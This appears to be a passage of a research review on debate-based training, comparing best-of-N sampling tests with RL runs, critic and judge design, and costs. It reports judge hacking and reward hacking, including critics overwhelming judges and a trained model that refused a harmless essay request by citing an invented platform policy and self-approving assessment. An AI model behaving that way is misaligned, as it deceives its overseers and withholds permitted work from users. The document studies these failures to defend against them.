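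A small case would have been enough to show the error. Suppose the factory needs a capacity of 9. A large machine provides 6 and costs 5, and a small one provides 3 and costs 2. The cheapest choice is three small machines, which cost 6. The program compares buying one small machine with buying two. Either way the factory also needs a large machine, so the total cost is 7 with one small machine and 9 with two. Because the cost rises, the program rules out buying more small machines, never tries three, and returns 7 instead of 6.

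When none of the critiques contains a working counterexample, the harshest may just be the ones that sound most damning, and they could count against correct programs as much as incorrect ones. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

It also makes the lack of private reasoning an important limitation. With time to work through examples before writing, Sonnet might have found the case with three small machines. Ordinary critiques would then have been more useful, but the effect on the benefit of selection is hard to predict. Selection adds most when good critiques are possible but rare, and private reasoning could make them common on some problems and possible but still rare on others.

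### Averaging critiques or choosing the harshest

Competition between the players added little, so something else must explain why the critic helped. The commenter who distinguished averaging over critiques from selecting the harshest one also compared the two, using the same number of critiques for each. Averaging had a large effect, while selecting the harshest had very little except on programming problems with rebuttals, where there were also signs of a benefit in the main analysis.

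A simple example shows why averaging can matter so much. Suppose that, across different critiques, the judge's scores average 0.6 for a correct solution and 0.5 for an incorrect one. Individual scores follow a bell curve around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With one critique each, the correct solution will score higher only about 64% of the time. With 50 critiques each, it will have the higher average about 99% of the time.

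If the critic draws ten critiques and keeps the harshest, both solutions lose about 0.31 on average. The correct one falls to 0.29 and the incorrect one to 0.19, so the gap between them doesn't change. For the gap to widen, the incorrect solution has to occasionally receive a devastating critique that the correct one doesn't, such as a real counterexample.

The main results average over 50 critiques, even for an unselected critic, so part of the apparent benefit of adding a critic comes from running the judge 50 times, each time with a different objection. Without a critic, the one-word judge read each solution only once, and running it again would have produced the same probabilities.

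Other research suggests that repetition alone wouldn't explain such a large effect. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick which of two attempts at a computer task had succeeded. Increasing the number of evaluations from one to sixteen raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) found that additional scores from a single AI judge gave an average gain of only 1.1%, and that adding different judge models worked better.

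By contrast, the commenter put the advantage of averaging over debates at about 20 percentage points, and found this surprising because recent research had shown no method of combining answers that beat a simple majority vote. Averaging over debates probably helps more because each critique gives the judge new material. These comparisons are rough because the tasks and measures differ, and because best-of-N can turn a slightly better ranking into a much more accurate final choice. A more direct test would have a reasoning judge evaluate each solution 50 times without a critic, then compare the averages with those from 50 critiques.

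Arcadia Alignment made part of this comparison by testing a reasoning judge on the programming problems. Reasoning considerably improved accuracy without a critic but hardly changed the results with critics and rebuttals. A critic therefore adds less to a judge that can reason than the main experiments suggest, though debate still had an advantage on these problems.

The experiments did not include such a check on puzzles or Lean proofs, where reasoning may have a different effect. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that answered without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons when the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

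The follow-up results suggest that critics helped mainly by raising many different objections, and that competing for the judge's verdict added little. If this holds elsewhere, developers could get much of the benefit of debate by prompting a critic for several critiques of each solution, without the instability of training two players against each other.

But the critiques were adversarial even without selection, because the researchers prompted the critic to argue that every solution was wrong. They used one set of prompts and did not test how much the results depended on the wording. A critic told to give a balanced assessment might have done as well when averaged over 50 attempts, or it might have endorsed the same wrong solutions that fooled the judge. Comparing the two would show whether the critic needs to be adversarial.

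## How well does a sampling test predict a real training run, and when is it worth its cost?

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of a sampling test and a training run using the same debate design, models and problems. Arcadia Alignment plans one. Kenton and colleagues discuss Arcadia's sampling results but did not run a sampling test on their own models. For now, the evidence comes from research on best-of-N with a single player, and from training runs on different models and tasks.

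### The argument for testing first

There are many ways to set up a debate, and each training run tests only one. Runs can be expensive, and their results vary. A sampling test needs no access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can use it on frontier models that only their developers can train. It also has no learning rate or batch size, so a difference between two designs can't come from the training settings.

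Training results vary a lot between runs. Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, to give answers that it would approve when acting as judge, and did this with five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the approval rate didn't rise. If a design goes wrong in three runs out of five, two runs of it will have different outcomes 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A developer who trains once with a critic and once without could easily mistake luck for the effect of the critic. Zhou's models learned from pairs of accepted and rejected answers, so results from debate training may vary more or less than these.

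Kenton and colleagues changed the learning rate and the make-up of each batch for debate, so their comparison with proposer-only training mixes the effect of the critic with the effect of those changes. But a sampling test has settings of its own, such as the size of the pool and whether the debaters can reason privately. It also can't show how quickly the players would learn. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, the critic improved only slowly, and picking the best critiques from a pool would not have revealed this.

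Outsiders can run a sampling test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they can't train the model to check the test's prediction. They could check a prediction about a small open model, but training one may be cheap enough that they could skip the test.

### How far best-of-N moves a model

Researchers often measure how far best-of-N or RL has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the changed model, they calculate how many times more likely it is than under the original model, and then average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use this formula:

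KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With ten draws, this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, so a typical selected output is about four times as likely as before. Twenty draws give 2.05 nats and a thousand give 5.9. Unlike RL, selection from a pool of 50 solutions is capped at log 50, or 3.9 nats, because it can do no more than pick the top solution every time.

It would be convenient if a best-of-10 test showed what an RL run looks like after moving the model 1.4 nats. Gao and colleagues found that it doesn't. They let a large reward model play the part of human raters, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimized language models against the imitations. With both methods, true quality (the large model's rating) rose and then fell. But RL had to move the model much further to produce the same gain or the same damage. The results fitted two different curves, in which d is the square root of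 the KL divergence:

true quality under best-of-n = d × (a − b × d)

true quality under RL = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000. So best-of-N with few draws can predict best-of-N with many, but its curve can't simply be reused for RL.

The relationship between the imitation's score and true quality was more similar across the methods. RL at first needed a larger rise in the score to achieve the same true quality, but its true quality later reached a higher peak. A debate test should therefore plot proposer accuracy against the judge score, not against the number of draws. Arcadia Alignment expects the slope of that line to carry over to RL better than the final accuracy.

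The training runs give some support for this. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a weakened judge with a rebuttal started out less correlated with the truth than the standard judge with only a critique, but its correlation declined at a similar rate. Proposer accuracy was nearly the same in both setups. They suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. A starting-point test measures only how good the judge is at the start, while best-of-N also gives some idea of how fast it deteriorates.

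However, Gao and colleagues trained only one player, against a fixed reward. In debate training, the critic changes while the proposer is learning, so the relationship between score and accuracy can change during the run. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### What selection from a pool misses

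Best-of-N uses about as many samples as one step of RL, and real training runs take many steps. Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-N still has a larger effect than one step, because selection acts on the outputs directly, while a weight update changes the model only slightly. In its experiments, selection raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points, and judge hacking sometimes appeared with only ten draws.

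This answers the objection about the size of the effect, but not the one about how RL compounds over many steps. Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely. If 0.1% of solutions contain a trick that always wins, best-of-10 raises the share to 1% at most. In RL, each step samples from a model that already uses the trick more often. If each step raises the odds of the trick by 10%, then after 100 steps the odds have grown nearly 14,000-fold, and more than 90% of solutions contain it.

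During RL, a model can also learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained models to answer general requests, such as writing a short essay, using rewards from various AI judges. Before training, they measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model that served as the standard of quality. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used a rubric but did not reason scored 89.7, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first scored 85.9.

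The model trained against the larger judge earned high rewards from it but scored poorly with gpt-oss-120b. The model trained against the smaller judge earned high ratings from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b. The measurement before training had ranked the two judges in the wrong order.

Worse, the high ratings came from a trick. When asked for an essay on personal habits, a small Llama model refused on the grounds that platform policy forbade writing text. It marked its response as finished, added an assessment approving of the refusal, and quoted a policy it had made up. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples and found the same trick in all of them. It fooled gpt-oss-120b, and the model also did very well on a separate benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge.

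The ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A pool of 50 answers from the original model would be very unlikely to contain the complete trick, and a training run of a few hundred steps would probably not have produced it either. These experiments had no critic. A competent one could have pointed out that the request was harmless, but this would have helped only if the judge believed it.

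Researchers can partly make up for this by adding known tricks to the pool. For example, they could write some solutions that contain an imaginary judge's approval, like those from Kenton and colleagues' proposer-only runs, and see whether critiques lower their scores. This tests the design's resistance to known tricks but can't find new ones.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The table shows Arcadia Alignment's sampling results alongside those of the two 2026 training projects. The sampling results are forecasts only in a loose sense, since nobody used them to predict these runs in advance and the Qwen results came out first.

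| Question | Sampling | Training | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a proposer without a critic learn to fool the judge? | Yes on programs, no on puzzles | Yes in the Gemini runs, but accuracy still rose in the Qwen runs | Both found mixed results |
| Does a critic help? | Usually | Yes when the critic also trains, except with the stronger Qwen judge | Broadly |
| Does a rebuttal help? | Yes on programs and puzzles, no on Lean proofs | Yes with a weakened judge, no with the standard one | Partly |
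| Does optimizing the critic help? | No clear benefit on average | Apparently essential in the Gemini project | No |
| Does the critic take over the judge? | Little sign of it | Yes in the Qwen runs, and in the Gemini runs without word limits | No |

The models, judges and tasks differ in every row, so agreement or disagreement is weak evidence about whether sampling works.

The last row is the most worrying, because a critic that controls the judge's verdicts can ruin a run. The sampling test may have missed this partly because the researchers told their critics to write one to three paragraphs. Kenton and colleagues' critic won by writing longer and longer critiques, which this instruction would have discouraged. The choice of measure also matters, because proposer accuracy won't change if a critic lowers every score equally. The same pool of scores could show how often the judge rejects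 correct solutions as the critic samples more critiques, and a steep rise would be an early warning of this problem.

### Why did a static critic work in one case and fail in the other?

Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was sufficient on most questions, but Kenton and colleagues conclude from preliminary runs with frozen critics that the critic must be trained alongside the proposer. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for these runs, so it is hard to judge how strong their evidence is.

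One possible explanation is noise, because the sampling test averaged over 50 critiques of each solution, while a training run normally uses one. Kenton and colleagues' standard judge could also solve most of the problems without a critic, so any critic had less to add.

Another explanation is that the proposer adapts. Over a long run, it has many chances to learn what a frozen critic misses, while in a sampling test it stays close to the original model. The *RLAC* experiments on code showed something similar. The static critic's tests exposed real errors less often as the proposer learned. The proposer also becomes more capable during training, so a critic that matched it at the start may not later. In the sampling test, the same model played both sides and neither improved.

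Measuring proposer accuracy throughout a frozen-critic run would help tell these explanations apart. If the proposer adapts to the frozen critic or outgrows it, the critic should help early in the run and stop helping later. If the cause is noise or a judge that needs no help, the critic should add little from the beginning.

Until someone publishes that, the sampling result is a good reason to use static critics to score a fixed set of solutions, but not to keep the critic frozen during a long training run, where the proposer's solutions keep changing.

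### Could a design fail the test and still train well?

Arcadia Alignment claims that a design's success under sampling is necessary but not sufficient for RL to work. It is clearly not sufficient, since a design can pass the sampling test and then fail in RL because of a trick that was too rare to sample. The claim that success is necessary would be more useful if it were true, because a developer could then safely discard every design that failed the test.

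For the very beginning of training, there is a good argument for it. With the exponential weights described earlier, a small amount of selection changes accuracy on a question by approximately:

change in accuracy = β × covariance of judge score and correctness

Here correctness is 1 or 0. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and correct ones score 0.6 on average while wrong ones score 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, so with β = 1 accuracy rises from 50% to about 52.5%. If the wrong solutions scored higher by the same amount, accuracy would fall to about 47.5%. An RL run would at first change the model in roughly the same direction, so a design that begins by rewarding wrong answers has a serious problem.

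But the players can change the covariance as they learn. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic improved over the first quarter of the run. A design could fail the test because the original model rarely finds errors, then work once training makes the model a better critic. The proposer can also learn to write solutions that are easier for the judge to check. Ordinary selection captures these changes only if the pool already contains good examples.

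A design can also fail a sampling test because of how the test is run. Arcadia Alignment's debaters couldn't reason privately, which made their critiques less convincing, and that alone might make a design do badly. A small set of questions can also hide a modest benefit. Even a design that shows no benefit without training may show one during training, as *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges about rebuttals.

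The static-critic conflict is the best available evidence against the necessity claim. If Kenton and colleagues are right that training the critic is essential, a developer who applied the claim strictly to the sampling results would have removed the part that made the design work. Their preliminary results don't prove this, but they make the strong form of the claim hard to accept.

A weaker version is easier to defend. If accuracy clearly falls as selection on the proposer increases, even with a critic present, the developer should change the design before training. If the test merely finds no benefit, the developer should find out why. The judge may already have been nearly perfect, like the stronger judge in the Qwen runs, or the test may have had too few questions.

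The same caution applies to another Arcadia Alignment claim, that a design which doesn't improve results on checkable tasks almost certainly won't improve them on fuzzy ones. The judge can solve many checkable tasks itself and hardly needs a critic for them. A design could fail to help on those tasks and still help on tasks the judge can't solve alone.

### What the tests and the runs cost

Arcadia Alignment estimates that its sampling test cost about $500 per question to generate debates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about $3 to judge them, or roughly $14,000 for 28 questions. The team behind the Qwen runs estimates that its longer debate cost about $2.50 per training step, or $250 for a 100-step run, which is half the cost of the sampling test on one question.

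Most of the difference in cost comes from the model, since Sonnet is far more expensive than a small open model, and much of the rest comes from the rebuttals. The table gives approximate figures for other combinations. The figures for sampling without rebuttals are based on every call costing the same. Those for sampling with the Qwen model are based on the prices the team paid, with 1,750 input tokens and 768 output tokens per call, and exclude the judge.

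| Test or run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Sampling, Sonnet, 28 questions, with rebuttals | $14,000 |
| Sampling, Sonnet, 28 questions, critiques only | $680 |
| Sampling, Qwen, 28 questions, with rebuttals | $650 |
| Sampling, Qwen, 28 questions, critiques only | $30 |
| One 100-step debate run, Qwen | $250 |
| Four designs with three seeds each, Qwen | $3,000 |

The full test makes little sense for a small model because it takes more compute than two training runs, and training gives a more direct answer. A test with critiques only takes about an eighth of the compute of one run, which is little enough to try first.

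For larger experiments, the balance shifts. Liu and colleagues used 64 A100 chips for about 120 hours when training against a reasoning judge, or 7,680 chip-hours for one run. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that is about $15,000. If a test can save the developer from a bad run, it pays for itself on average when:

chance of preventing a bad run × cost of the run > cost of the test

To break even, a $14,000 test would need a 91% chance of preventing a $15,360 run, while a $680 test would need only about a 4% chance. If the run costs $1 million, even the $14,000 test needs only a 1.4% chance. These figures leave out the loss from wrongly rejecting a good design, which is another reason not to treat a null result as a failure.

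The cost of testing a change also depends on what changes. Researchers can show the same debates to a different judge, or give the judge new instructions, for about $3 a question. Changing the critic's prompt costs nearly the full $500, because they have to generate every critique and rebuttal again. Sampling is therefore a much cheaper way to compare judges than to compare critic prompts.

Dropping the rebuttals would also allow a better test for the same money. Critiques alone cost about $24 a question, so $14,000 would pay for about 580 questions instead of 28. If results varied as much between questions as before, the uncertainty in the average would fall to less than a quarter of its previous size. That could be enough to detect the modest benefit from optimizing the critic that the original experiments might have missed.

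### Testing in stages

These costs suggest starting with the cheapest test that could rule a design out, and moving on only if the design passes. Every stage needs problems with known answers, even if the developer eventually wants to train on tasks whose answers aren't known.

The developer can first check, on a few hundred solutions, whether the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. If it isn't, debate is unlikely to help, and the developer should look for a stronger critic or harder problems. The developer should then check whether the judge's recall falls when the critic is mistaken, as it did in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Part of such a drop can occur because those problems are harder, so the developer should also test the judge on the same problems without a critic. If the critic's mistakes cause the drop, the judge trusts the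 critic too much to be used in training, where the critic will learn to bluff.

Zhou offers another measure for this stage, which needs no optimization:

risk = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers the judge approves

For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judging its own work, this risk was about 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51. Training then raised the judge's approval rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Across Zhou's experiments, settings with higher risk generally had worse judge hacking. A critic should lower the risk to be worth testing further. Judge agreement was a poor predictor of the results of Liu and colleagues' training runs, so passing these checks is only weak evidence that a design will work, and the developer should use them only to rule designs out.

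The next stage is a sampling test with critiques but no rebuttals, on as many questions as the budget allows and with some known tricks added to the pool. The developer should stop and revise the design if accuracy falls as the proposer draws more solutions, or if the judge rejects many more correct solutions as the critic draws more critiques. A test in which stronger critiques make no difference isn't a reason to stop. Rebuttals are worth adding on a handful of questions if the critic seems to be winning with false objections.

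After that, the developer can train a small open model in three ways: with no critic, with a static critic and with a trained critic. Running each version with three seeds would cost about $2,250 at the Qwen team's price for a 100-step debate run. Running the sampling test on the same model first would add little to the cost and provide the missing paired comparison. A hundred steps would have been enough to show the Qwen critic overwhelming its judge, which began after about 50 steps, but far too few to show the fake-policy trick. At least one run should therefore last 1,000 steps or more, at about $2,500 per 1,000 steps. The developer should compare accuracy at the end of each run, not at its peak. If training with the critic hasn't beaten proposer-only training by then, or the critic wins nearly every debate, the design isn't ready for a larger model.

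A test on a small model can't fully replace a test on a large one. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overoptimized to about the same extent, which is mildly encouraging, but they tried only those two sizes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, two Qwen models did much worse on the outside benchmark than a Llama model trained the same way, so the tricks a model learns may depend on which model training starts from.

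The full run therefore needs a stopping rule too. The developer can keep a set of problems with known answers out of the training data and pause the run if rewards keep rising while the judge's verdicts become less accurate. Regularly reading a sample of the proposer's solutions would also help. The fake policies were obvious to anyone who read a few, but the judges kept giving them high marks.
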